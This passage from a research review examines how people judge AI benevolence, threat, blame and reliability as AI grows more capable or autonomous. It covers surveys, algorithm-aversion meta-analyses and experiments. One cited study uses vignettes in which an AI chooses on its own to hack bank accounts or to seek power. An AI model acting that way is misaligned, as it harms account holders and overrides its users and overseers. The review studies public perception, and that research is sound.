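The participants were British users of Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compared 1,510 American Prolific users with a more representative sample of 1,099 Americans in late 2024. The Prolific users saw AI as less threatening, even after adjustment for demographic differences. They were also more likely to have talked with a robot or AI (64% compared with 29%). British Prolific users may likewise see AI as less threatening than other Britons do. That would more obviously affect their average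 ratings than how those ratings change with intelligence, but a more fearful population could react differently to greater intelligence.

### An assistant with more functions

People usually infer a real system's intelligence from what they see, rather than being told to accept an expert panel's verdict. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, tested a small version of this in July 2026 with 270 American Reddit users. Participants installed a browser extension that showed an AI assistant beside a Reddit post about COVID-19 vaccines. The assistant only summarised the post for some participants, while for others it also tagged the topic and checked the facts. About half of each group also saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output. The researchers had prepared the text in advance with Claude 4.8, so everyone in a given condition saw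 the same text.

Most participants (90%) correctly reported whether the assistant had one function or several, but seeing three functions did not reliably make it seem more intelligent. The estimated effect was small and positive, and it was no longer significant after Mao and colleagues corrected for testing twelve effects. Perceived benevolence, which they measured with items such as "This AI assistant has my best interests in mind", hardly changed. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether perceived intelligence affects perceived benevolence, because the extra functions did not raise perceived intelligence enough to test this. It does show that people may not think a system is more able just because it can do more.

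Participants who thought the assistant was more intelligent also thought it was more benevolent. Those who rated its intelligence one standard deviation higher rated its benevolence 0.36 higher, after controlling for how human-like it seemed. Perceived intelligence was more strongly linked to perceived ability, at 0.65. There was no sign that people who were impressed by the assistant suspected its motives.

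This second result is only a correlation because the experiment did not control how intelligent participants found the assistant. They rated its intelligence and benevolence in the same survey, after the same few minutes with it. Someone who agreed with what it wrote about vaccines might have rated it higher on everything. Perceived benevolence could also have influenced perceived intelligence, as in Asch's experiment.

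The experiment itself is a reason to be cautious about such correlations. Seeing three functions raised the number of functions people thought the assistant had, with a standardised effect of 0.40, and that perception was strongly associated with perceived intelligence (0.60). If the association were entirely causal, seeing three functions should have raised perceived intelligence by about 0.24 (0.40 × 0.60). The measured effect was 0.13. The margin of error covers both figures, but effects estimated from correlations within one questionnaire are often larger than those measured in experiments.

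### Has opinion soured as AI has improved?

Public opinion of AI has become somewhat more negative over the past few years, as we would expect if people read worse intentions into AI as it becomes more capable. But neither the timing of the change nor the survey questions fit that claim well.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) tracks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes Americans feel more concerned or more excited. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) tracks whether they think AI does more harm than good.

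| Year | More concerned than excited (Pew) | More harm than good (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 40% |
| 2025 | 50% | 31% |
| 2026 | 52% | 39% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. AI has become far more capable since then, but overall concern has stayed about the same. The share of people who see more harm than good fell and then returned almost to its starting level. On either measure, the public does not seem to grow more suspicious with each improvement.

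Concern about AI also moved in opposite directions in different age groups, even though the technology was the same. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% to 55%, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Worries about jobs may explain the difference. Over two years, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%, according to Pew Research Center. Young people could fear for their careers without doubting AI's benevolence.

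AI may have improved more than the public thinks. Gallup found that between 2023 and 2026 the share of Americans who thought AI did worse than people fell by seven percentage points for driving a car and by five for giving medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds moved to "about as well", not "better". So perceived ability rose modestly, while perceived harm ended up where it started. This doesn't support the claim, but the questions about ability and harm are too loosely related for the result to be strong evidence against it.

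An earlier survey, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis's *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (2023), fits the claim better. It compared the views of American adults in 2021 and 2023. Only nine of 93 measures changed significantly, but these included the perceived threat from AI and the belief that current AI can think analytically, which both rose. Respondents also reported seeing more stories about AI, so the increase in perceived threat could reflect what AI could do, what the media reported about it, or both. Respondents could also see AI as a threat without thinking it has bad intentions. Pauketat and colleagues warn against reading much into a trend with only two data points.

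Few surveys measure whether people think AI is benevolent. The Collective Intelligence Project, which polls people around the world about AI, did so in three rounds of about 1,000 people each during 2025, asking how far they trusted AI chatbots to act in their best interests (*A global snapshot of trust and AI*). In one round, 50% trusted their chatbot to do so. The organisation's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that, over the whole year, 55% trusted AI chatbots and only about 34% trusted the companies that make them. Many people evidently separate a chatbot's intentions from its maker's, so a fall in trust towards AI companies needn't mean that the machines seem less benevolent.

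People seem to judge AI less favorably when the question is about the technology in general. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), only 28.9% of Americans said generative AI could operate in the public's best interest. The two figures come from different populations and questions, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if people judge their own assistant as an individual and "AI" as a group.

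None of these questions about good will has been asked for long enough to show a trend. Even a long series would not separate the effect of rising capability from the effects of layoffs, accidents and news coverage. A better test would compare people whose assistant receives a major upgrade with similar people whose assistant stays the same, asking both groups before and after the upgrade how capable they think the assistant is and whether they think it wants what is good for them.

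## Do autonomy and conflicting interests matter more than skill?

Conflicting interests affect how benevolent an AI seems much more than skill does. Autonomy mainly affects how threatening people find AI and how much they blame it for harm. There is little evidence on whether autonomy makes an AI seem less benevolent.

AI systems often gain skill and freedom together, so it is easy to mistake skill for the cause of users' wariness. A company that releases a better coding assistant may also let it work overnight without asking permission. If users then become warier, they may be reacting to the assistant no longer asking permission, or to a suspicion that it puts the company's interests ahead of theirs, rather than to the better code.

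### Whose interests the system serves

In one of the nine studies in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023), 154 people rated real AI systems that predated ChatGPT. They rated game-playing systems such as AlphaGo and virtual assistants such as Siri almost equally competent (3.65 and 3.68 out of 5), but rated the assistants warmer (3.11 against 2.66). Perceived skill can't explain the gap in warmth, but a difference in interests could, because an assistant works for its user while a game-playing system tries to beat its opponent. Assistants also talk politely, which may account for some of the gap.

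An experiment with 901 people directly varied the interests of a fictional system. Some read that its designers rewarded it for helping people with their goals, and others read that they rewarded it for pursuing other goals. The description had only a slight effect. Ratings of how well the system's interests matched people's own were 3.31 and 3.15, respectively, and the estimated indirect effect on warmth was 0.09 points.

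Interests had a larger effect when people played with an AI for money. In the last study, 1,040 people played two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with AI agents that had learned by trial and error. Each player received ten tokens and decided how many to send to the other, who received five times that number:

player's tokens = 10 − tokens sent + 5 × tokens the other player sent

Two players each finish with 10 tokens if they both send nothing and 50 if they both send everything. McKee and colleagues trained the agents to give low, moderate or high weight to their partner's rewards. In the first round, participants' average warmth ratings were 2.26, 2.80 and 3.08, respectively. The difference between agents explained about 9% of the variation in warmth ratings at that point and 31% after two rounds, once participants had seen how much the agents shared.

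The same study varied autonomy by having some agents start choosing as soon as the round began and others wait for the participant to click a button. Participants rated the agents that started by themselves as more competent (3.68 against 3.36), although waiting for a click doesn't make an agent any worse at the game.

Perceived competence therefore reflects more than skill. It rises when an agent acts without prompting, and in the Coins studies it was also higher for selfish agents than for prosocial ones. People who dislike agents they rate as competent may be objecting to the agents' independence or selfishness rather than their skill.

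Perceived warmth predicted how many tokens people sent in both rounds, but perceived competence did so only in the second. For someone who would otherwise have sent five tokens in the second round, one more point of perceived warmth corresponds to sending about 5.8, and one more point of perceived competence to about 5.3. In Coins, competence counted slightly against an agent. This may be because the rules let a Coins player use its skill to take things from its partner, while a player in the token game can only decide how much to give.

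### Freedom to refuse an order

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, studied how the perceived autonomy of robots affects whether people accept them. According to *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023), a survey of the field, 176 Americans watched videos of robots that either could disregard human commands or could only obey them. Participants who saw the autonomous robots perceived a greater threat both to things such as jobs, resources and safety and to human identity and uniqueness. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) adds that the two kinds of threat together statistically accounted for people's more negative attitudes towards the autonomous robots.

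A robot that can refuse an order is autonomous, but it can also act against its owner's wishes, so this experiment mixed autonomy with a possible conflict of interest. A robot vacuum cleaner that picks its own cleaning times is also autonomous, but few people would find it threatening.

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, tried to separate autonomy from sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. In four preregistered experiments, 2,702 American adults read about Corion, a fictional assistant that did calculations, solved problems, and searched for and summarised information. The autonomous Corion could turn itself on and choose its own goals, for example by stopping its calculations to read about wind and heat. The non-autonomous version stayed off until someone turned it on. The sentient Corion had moods and felt intense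 pleasure at a cool breeze, while the non-sentient one felt nothing. Corion's listed tasks were always the same, so the descriptions varied its autonomy and sentience but not its stated skills.

Participants then rated how harmful AI in general might be, for example to future generations. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, in standard deviations. The autonomy figures for Experiments 3 and 4 were converted from the published test statistics.

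| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | Not significant |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | Not significant |

Autonomy raised perceived harm every time, but only slightly, with an average effect of about 0.16 when weighted by sample size. At that size, a random reader of the autonomous description would see more harm in AI than a random reader of the other description about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Yet the description greatly changed how autonomous Corion seemed, raising its average rating from 12 to 75 out of 100 in Experiment 1.

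Pauketat and colleagues conclude that autonomy increases perceived threat more than sentience does. That conclusion depends on Experiments 3 and 4, which varied both traits. When sentience was tested alone, it had about as large an effect as autonomy, probably because people who read only that Corion was sentient assumed it was also autonomous. In Experiment 2, sentience raised perceived autonomy by 1.64 standard deviations. Descriptions of skill could easily have the same problem, since people who read only that an AI is highly intelligent may assume it also makes its own decisions.

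Autonomy did not change support for banning advanced AI in any of the experiments. This is limited evidence that autonomy has no effect on support, because its effect on perceived harm was so small. In Experiment 4, the correlation between perceived harm and support for bans was 0.58. If autonomy affected support only through perceived harm, and the correlation were entirely causal, the expected effect would be about 0.06 standard deviations (0.11 × 0.58). Even a sample of 1,451 people is too small to detect that reliably. Pauketat and colleagues note that the autonomous robots in the 2017 study did increase support for halting robotics research, perhaps because people are more alarmed by a machine that ignores orders than by one that reads about the weather.

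None of these questions measured whether participants thought Corion meant well. Participants who read about the autonomous version in Experiment 1 found AI more threatening, but they also agreed more strongly that people should treat AI with respect and not damage it (d = 0.44). The closest evidence on benevolence is an earlier finding, which Pauketat and colleagues mention in their review, that perceiving an AI as autonomous makes people see it as less warm and more competent. If that holds up, autonomy alone could make an AI seem both more competent and colder, a pattern that people attribute to skill.

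### Machines that seem to have feelings

People can also be uneasy about machines that appear to have an inner life, a reaction some researchers call the "uncanny valley of the mind". Earlier research cited by Pauketat and colleagues found that people were more scared of an AI that could both think and feel than of one that could only think or only feel. An AI that becomes more fluent may also seem more emotional, so people could mistake their discomfort at its apparent feelings for discomfort at its skill.

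However, people don't always want to avoid a machine they credit with a mind. In an experiment from *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), videos persuaded some participants that robots could have a conscious mind. These participants saw robots as a greater threat to what makes humans distinctive (5.06 against 4.08), but not as a greater threat to safety or jobs. They also expected to be more comfortable in shops and restaurants staffed by robots, and were more interested in having a robot companion.

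How AI is described can change whether people think it has intentions, even if the AI stays the same. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed Americans short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, while another group watched no video. Among the 470 participants, those who saw the companion video credited language models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions and remembering things. A second study, with 604 people nine months later, found the same.

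People can find a language model kind or unkind if they think of it as a companion, but not if they think of it as a tool, because a tool has no motives to judge. If companies market their more capable models as companions, the marketing may lead people to start judging the models' motives, which is another reason to be careful about blaming skill.

### Blame when an AI chooses the means

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that people's judgments of an AI can change a lot when its skill does not. About 160 people from the UK and US read a story in which an AI hacked hundreds of bank accounts. In one version, a user ordered it to make money by breaking into the accounts. In another, the user asked it only to "generate money quickly" and the AI decided to hack the bank. In a third, the user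 talked about his political plans without asking for anything, and the AI began to seek power, choosing both the goal and the means. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the AI and the user each caused the losses and how much blame each deserved.

| What the AI chose | AI: cause | User: cause | AI: blame | User: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither goal nor means | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The means | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
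| The goal and the means | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Participants blamed the AI about 26 points more when it chose the harmful method itself, though it was equally good at hacking in every version. In an earlier study of 50 people, which used a similar story, participants' explanations also mentioned autonomy more often than capability (20% of responses versus 6%). They mentioned intent and foreseeability most often, at 26%.

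Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference. This is surprising because the power-seeking AI had the most obvious conflict with human interests. Perhaps people think an agent that decides by itself to rob a bank has already shown it doesn't care who gets hurt, so its ultimate aim adds little. But with just over 50 people per version, the study could have missed a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

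The stories also differed in more than the AI's freedom. The user who ordered the hacking was a criminal, while the user who asked for money was only vague, so some of the shift in blame reflects the user's conduct. As with the darts players, people can also assign blame without perceiving malice.

People did not treat the autonomous AI quite like a person either. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human decided to hack the bank, participants gave the human about 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same decision. Another study split the AI into a language model, which planned the hacking, and an agentic tool, which carried it out. When the AI had chosen the means, participants blamed the tool more than the model (79 against 70), even though planning the hack arguably takes more intelligence than making the transfers.

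### When harm lowers blame

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 513 Americans read about Jarvis, who used a polluting fertiliser on a potato field. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions. Jarvis either knew or did not know about the pollution, and the weather determined whether anyone became ill.

People usually blame a person more if an action turns out badly. But when Jarvis was a robot, participants blamed him less if people fell ill than if rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect. One explanation they offer is that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. Another is that people use blame to teach, and they want to correct the robot after a near miss but whoever was in charge of it after a disaster.

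The effect needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. It was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when the robot didn't know (p = 0.078). The bank-hacking studies can't confirm or refute it, because every story ended in large losses. They cast some doubt on the idea that people excuse an AI once they find a responsible human. When Carro and Lagnado added a negligent developer to the story, participants held the user less responsible but judged the AI much as before.

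*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 people. Participants blamed an AI's designers and users more when its decision seemed more harmful, but this had little or no effect on how much they blamed the AI itself. Blame for the AI depended most on whether participants thought blaming a machine made sense at all. A low blame rating for an AI may therefore come from someone who thinks it meant well, or from someone who thinks it can't be guilty of anything.

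The farming experiment also contains some of the most direct evidence on perceived malice. Participants rated how far they agreed that Jarvis "wanted to pollute the groundwater". They agreed more when he knew what the fertiliser would do, and his knowledge accounted for about 13% of the variation that the other factors did not explain. Even then, the average rating was below the midpoint, so people generally did not think he wanted the pollution. Ratings did not differ significantly between the robot, the human and the company.

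A more capable AI should be better at foreseeing the side effects of its actions, so if it goes ahead anyway, people may be more likely to think it wanted those effects. Like Heider's reasoning about skill, this applies only once the AI has done something harmful.

### Has anyone isolated skill?

Some experiments come close to varying an AI's skill while keeping its autonomy and interests the same.

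| Experiments | Skill | Interests | Autonomy | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Varied | Varied separately | Same | Rated warmth |
| Chatbots with set levels of competence | Varied | Same | Same | Rated warmth |
| Trust game with skill scores | Varied | Varied separately | Not described | Sent tokens |
| OmegaAI | Varied | Not described | Mostly not described | Rated morality, trust and danger |
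| Token game | Same | Varied | Varied separately | Rated warmth and competence, sent tokens |
| Corion | Same | Not described | Varied | Rated harm from AI |
| Bank hacking | Same | Changed with autonomy | Varied | Rated blame |

Only the first two vary skill while holding autonomy and conflicting interests fixed, and measure warmth. In the first Coins study, selfishness lowered warmth ratings about ten times as much as skill did on average. Whether skill raises or lowers warmth also seems to depend on whose interests the AI serves. Skill made the helpful chatbots seem warmer, and in Coins it probably made only the selfish agent seem colder.

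Even these experiments, which held the agents' actual autonomy constant, did not measure whether participants thought the more skilled agents were also more autonomous. A player who sees one agent move purposefully and another wander at random could easily conclude that only the first makes its own decisions.

The same doubt applies to robots. Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and Livingstone (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, showed people a very human-looking android or a more mechanical humanoid robot. Participants found the android more threatening than the mechanical robot when told that the robot they saw could outperform humans at physical and mental tasks. Without that information, there was no significant difference. This suggests that ability seems more threatening in a machine that looks human, but people may have assumed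 that a superhuman android would also act independently. The experiment also measured threat, not perceived motives.

No experiment in the table varies skill, autonomy and interests together, which is a serious gap because real agents often gain skill and autonomy in the same release. Suppose that greater skill raises an assistant's perceived good will by 0.2 points and that working without permission lowers it by 0.5. An upgrade that does both would lower it by 0.3. The company might conclude that people distrust capable assistants, and so delay the next improvement. But if it brought back the permission requests, users would rate the assistant's good will 0.2 points higher than before the upgrade.

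The effects of skill, autonomy and conflicting interests may also depend on one another. A skilled agent with conflicting interests can't do much damage if it has to ask before every step, so people may mind its skill only when it can act freely. To test this, researchers would need eight versions of the same agent, covering every combination of high and low skill, high and low autonomy, and shared and conflicting interests. They would also need to ask participants how free they thought each version was, whose interests it served, and whether it meant well.

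## Is reluctance to rely on algorithms about their motives or their mistakes?

Reluctance to rely on algorithms seems to come mostly from doubts about how well they do the job. People tend to prefer an algorithm when they think it outperforms humans and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. Doubts about a system's values matter more in areas such as moral advice and weapons. However, few experiments have separated doubts about goodwill from doubts about ability, so researchers know much less about the role of motives than that of mistakes.

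### Aversion and appreciation

Researchers have compared human judgment with statistical rules since at least 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on clinical prediction (described in The Decision Lab's *Algorithm Aversion*). A 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey popularized the term "algorithm aversion". In one of their experiments, participants and a statistical model both used application data to predict how well business students had done. Some participants first watched the model work through practice cases and make errors. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own. Most of those who had not seen the model at work chose its predictions, while most of those who had seen it chose their own, although the model was more accurate.

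The model was a formula with nothing to gain from misleading anyone, so its mistakes are the natural explanation for people's reluctance to rely on it. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, summarise one account of why mistakes put people off. On this account, people think algorithms err systematically and humans err randomly, and wrongly conclude that human judgment could come close to perfection.

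In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite pattern, which they called algorithm appreciation. In one experiment, people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received advice, and could then revise their guess. Everyone got the same advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. Studies like this measure how far people move towards the advice:

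weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 160 pounds, receives advice of 180 and settles on 168 has moved 8 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so their weight of advice is 40%. Participants gave more weight to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

The two findings are compatible. Participants in the weight experiment had not seen the algorithm make errors, and in the 2015 experiment, most people who had not seen the model's errors also chose it. The preference for algorithms also weakened when Logg and colleagues had people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the choice Dietvorst and colleagues had offered.

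If people avoid algorithms because the algorithms make mistakes, they should avoid better algorithms less. Doubts about motives may persist even as algorithms improve. A saver who suspects that an investment program steers her towards funds that pay its maker has no reason to worry less when the program becomes more skilled, and she might worry more because it could be better at persuading her.

### How large is the aversion?

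Three meta-analyses from 2025 pool the research on how people respond to AI compared with humans: Li, Lai and Wang; Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, in *Not all AI is created equal*; and *AI aversion or appreciation?*, by Xin Qin and colleagues. The averages below are in standard deviations (Cohen's d), and a negative number means that people responded less favourably to AI than to humans.

| Meta-analysis | Effects pooled | Participants | Average effect |
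|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Lai and Wang | 287 | 119,358 | −0.15 |
| Zehnle and colleagues | 440 | 76,142 | −0.21 |
| Qin and colleagues: AI seems abler and personal treatment unnecessary | 442 in both rows | 82,078 in both rows | 0.27 |
| Qin and colleagues: all other tasks | | | −0.50 |

The overall aversion is small. If responses follow a bell curve, a gap of −0.15 means that about 56% of people judging a human respond more favourably than the average person judging an AI. But Li, Lai and Wang pooled effects that vary widely, from −2.04 to 1.53, and they attribute about 93% of the variation to real differences between studies rather than to chance.

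Aversion has also been shrinking. Li, Lai and Wang estimate that the gap moves in AI's favour by 0.02 standard deviations a year. At that rate, the average gap would close in seven or eight years. Zehnle and colleagues find that aversion has come close to zero in the most recent years, particularly in judgments of performance and competence. We would expect this decline if people were reacting to AI's mistakes, because AI was improving over the same period. But people were also getting used to AI, which could produce the same trend.

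Most of the pooled studies are too old to show how people regard current systems. For example, Qin and colleagues list no articles later than 2022, so almost all of their results predate the release of ChatGPT.

### When more ability stops helping

Qin and colleagues explain why people are averse to AI for some tasks and appreciate it for others. People prefer AI only if it seems more capable than humans at the task and personal treatment seems unnecessary, as when someone wants a forecast of a product's sales. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives separate results for each combination of perceived capability and perceived need for personal treatment. The figures here exclude eight outliers.

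| | AI seems abler than humans | AI does not seem abler |
|---|---|---|
| Personal treatment seems unnecessary | 0.27 | −0.47 |
| Personal treatment seems necessary | −0.43 | −0.36 |

When personal treatment seems unnecessary, the AI's perceived ability makes a large difference of 0.74 standard deviations. When it seems necessary, ability makes almost no difference, and people prefer humans either way. Dividing the tasks at their median ratings gives a similar result (−0.36 for more capable AI and −0.40 for the rest). So the mistakes explanation works well for sales forecasts but not for tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer. People resist AI for these tasks even though it has done at least as well as humans, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*.

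The demand for personal treatment could equally reflect doubt about an AI's ability or about its benevolence. A patient might ask for a human doctor because she thinks an AI can't take her unusual medical history into account, or because she thinks it could but doesn't care whether she recovers. We can't tell from this meta-analysis which doubt explains the demand.

These are also comparisons between tasks, not experiments that made one AI more capable. Coders rated how capable AI seemed at each task and how much the task called for personal treatment, so the participants may have seen the tasks differently. MIT Sloan gives the example of software that ranks job applications. A recruiter may find the task impersonal and think the software does it better than people, while the applicants may find it very personal and dislike the software.

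Li, Lai and Wang also find that, with other factors held constant, acceptance was 0.475 standard deviations higher when people perceived the AI as more capable than humans, although only 21 of the 287 effects fell into that category. The AI's reliability, meaning how few errors it made, had no detectable effect (−0.08). People may care less about an AI's error rate than about whether it does better than the human they would otherwise use.

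### How people react to a mistake

As a system improves, fewer people ever see it fail. A system that errs in 10% of cases has an 88% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 cases, if the cases are independent. With a 1% error rate, the chance is 18%.

Each mistake could damage trust more when mistakes are rare, though. *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, 2022) describes a "perfect automation schema", the belief that machines are nearly free of error, which may make people less forgiving when one fails. Trust also falls quickly when an algorithm fails at something people consider easy, according to *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026). With the error rates above, each visible mistake would have to reduce trust almost five times as much to cancel the benefit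 of the improvement (0.88/0.18). That seems unlikely for most tools, but it might happen with an assistant that solves hard problems and then miscounts the items on a list.

Trust also depends on more than the number of mistakes an algorithm makes. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people in September 2024 to act as military operators looking for security risks or as moderators protecting children on social media. Each participant saw a simulated classifier label 14 images. Most participants saw it make one mistake, a false alarm that was either minor or severe and came at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. The rest saw no mistakes. Participants then rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 5.

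Freel and colleagues found that trust depended on when the mistake came and how severe it was, as well as on accuracy. They worry that a company could arrange a system's outputs to end on a success, and so earn more trust than the system deserves. Earlier experiments with robots produced conflicting results about timing. One found that failures reduced trust most at the end of a task, while another found that severe errors did more damage at the beginning.

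Two people can watch equally accurate systems and trust them to different degrees because they saw the results in a different order. This can happen even if neither person has any view about the system's motives, and it complicates the idea that greater competence will cure aversion.

### Distrust of a system's values

Everett and colleagues distinguish performance trust (confidence that a system works reliably and well) from moral trust (confidence that it is ethical and sincere). They describe a 2026 preprint by Scott Claessens and Jim Everett that examined both kinds of trust across 20 AI systems. People who rated a system higher on either performance or morality tended to trust it more overall. Performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for some systems, such as the AI in Google Maps, and morality was for others, such as autonomous killer drones.

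This makes sense given what could go wrong. A driver mostly worries that a navigation app will send her the wrong way, and a better app removes that worry. Greater accuracy won't reassure someone who objects to letting a machine decide whom to kill. Everett and colleagues note that autonomous weapons could be more efficient than human soldiers, but that people strongly disapprove of them, largely because they see the weapons as less moral. However, the 20-system results are correlations, and people who already trust a system may rate both its performance and its morality more generously.

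Moral advice is another case in which the objection isn't about errors. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett ran four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants and found that people expect AI moral advisers to be more utilitarian, meaning more willing to judge actions by their overall consequences, and distrust utilitarian advisers. A utilitarian adviser might wish everyone well and still recommend sacrificing the person who asked for its help. That person could reasonably doubt its good will towards her without thinking it malicious or incompetent.

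Such doubts don't always change what people do. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgments by similar amounts after hearing from either.

Seeing a language model as intelligent seems to encourage people to take its advice. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked people which mental states they thought a language model had, then let them revise their answers in a decision task after seeing its advice. People who credited the model with more intelligence took its advice more often. Those who credited it with more capacity for experience, such as feeling emotions, took its advice less often, if anything. As in Wang and colleagues' cooperation games, perceived intelligence did not appear to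 make people wary.

People also respond to signs of quality in advisers generally. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers 17,296 people, finds that they move 32% of the way towards advice from an adviser described as poor and 48% of the way towards advice from one described as good. So the result for language models may reflect an ordinary preference for competent advice. It doesn't show that people think an intelligent model cares about them, because people can take good advice without caring about the adviser's motives.

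Few studies have taken the more direct approach of varying an assistant's good will and testing whether people use it less. *The Effect of AI Benevolence on Humans' Trust and Use* (2025) notes that research on trust in AI has concentrated on ability and on integrity or transparency.

### The same loss for different reasons

Alarcon and colleagues varied a partner's apparent reasons for letting people down in a game played for real money. Each participant was a banker who started with $50 and lent a runner between $1 and $13 in each of five rounds. The runner, either a person or a small humanoid robot called NAO, collected boxes in a virtual maze to earn money and then decided how much to send back. The researchers had recorded the runner's actions in advance.

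In the third and fourth rounds, the runner disappointed the banker in one of three ways:

- **Lack of ability:** the runner bumped into buildings and wandered into areas with no boxes.
- **Lack of benevolence:** the runner mostly collected red boxes, which earned money for the runner alone.
- **Lack of integrity:** the runner performed well but sent back less than it had promised.

The banker got the same amount back in every case, so the design separates the reason for a loss from its size. In most of the games described earlier, people also lost more when their partner was selfish.

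Alarcon and colleagues did not detect a difference in how much bankers cut their loans after clumsiness, selfishness or a broken promise. If motives matter to people beyond the money, selfishness and broken promises should have led to larger cuts than clumsiness. Clumsiness lowered ratings of the runner's ability the most, but the three kinds of failure did not have detectably different effects on perceived benevolence or integrity. None of these results depended on whether the runner was a human or a robot. Over time, participants lent more to the robot than to the human.

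However, the experiment had only 44 participants, or about 15 for each kind of failure. A simple comparison of two groups that small would reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more, so a moderate effect of motives could easily have gone unnoticed. A difference between humans and robots would be even harder to find, with about seven people for each combination of failure and partner. Oddly, a runner who visibly collected boxes for itself did not seem detectably less benevolent than a clumsy one. Either the study was too small to detect a difference or participants didn't take the red boxes as a sign of selfishness. In both cases, the study can't show that motives don't matter.

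### From an adviser to an agent

Perceived ability probably matters when people supervise AI, as it does when they take its advice. More than half of the effects that Li, Lai and Wang pooled (153 of 287) concern AI that acts with little or no human intervention, so their result for capability doesn't rest only on AI that gives advice.

They also find that people accept AI less when it acts than when it only advises, by 0.335 standard deviations. Suppose a company replaces an AI that suggests refunds with one that issues them itself and that people think outperforms the company's staff. If the two effects simply add up, the freedom to act would cancel out most of the 0.475 gain from ability, leaving a rise in acceptance of 0.14 standard deviations, with a margin of error that easily includes zero.

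Motives may matter more for an agent than they did for the statistical model in the 2015 experiment. Li, Lai and Wang cite Vanneste and Puranam's finding that people who see an AI as an agent are more averse to being betrayed by it and hold it to a higher standard of trust. The classic studies of algorithm aversion could hardly detect this, because people have little reason to think about betrayal when a formula predicts students' results.

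The preference for personal treatment is less likely to carry over to oversight, at least in the same form, because it reflects how people want an AI to treat them, and an overseer is often supervising how an AI treats someone else. Like the recruiter in MIT Sloan's example, the overseer may consider a task routine when the person affected considers it personal.

Attitudes toward AI also may not predict how an overseer will act. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but rated AI and human advice about equally when they only had to evaluate it. Overseers have to decide whether to approve an agent's actions, so surveys in which people only rate AI outputs may underestimate overseers' reluctance to rely on AI.

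Ignoring an adviser also differs from ignoring an agent, because the adviser's suggestion then has no effect while the agent's action goes ahead. The same distrust that leads people to disregard advice would have to make an overseer pay attention and step in to stop the agent. Advice experiments can't show whether it does, which is a question about automation bias and override behaviour.

Li and colleagues' 2024 review of trust research lists less monitoring and more delegation among the behaviours that researchers treat as signs of trust. Whether these behaviours are a good result depends on the person's role. They are sensible ways to save effort for someone using a reliable forecasting tool, but an overseer who does the same may have stopped doing her job, and she would be less likely to see the mistakes that could change her mind.

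## When is suspicion warranted, and what does misjudged intent cost an overseer?

Suspicion of an AI system is warranted when evidence about that system makes harm likely enough to justify stopping it. Intelligence alone is weak evidence of what the system will try to do. But a more capable system could cause more damage if it failed, so an overseer can have good reason to stop it more readily even if she doesn't think its intentions are any worse.

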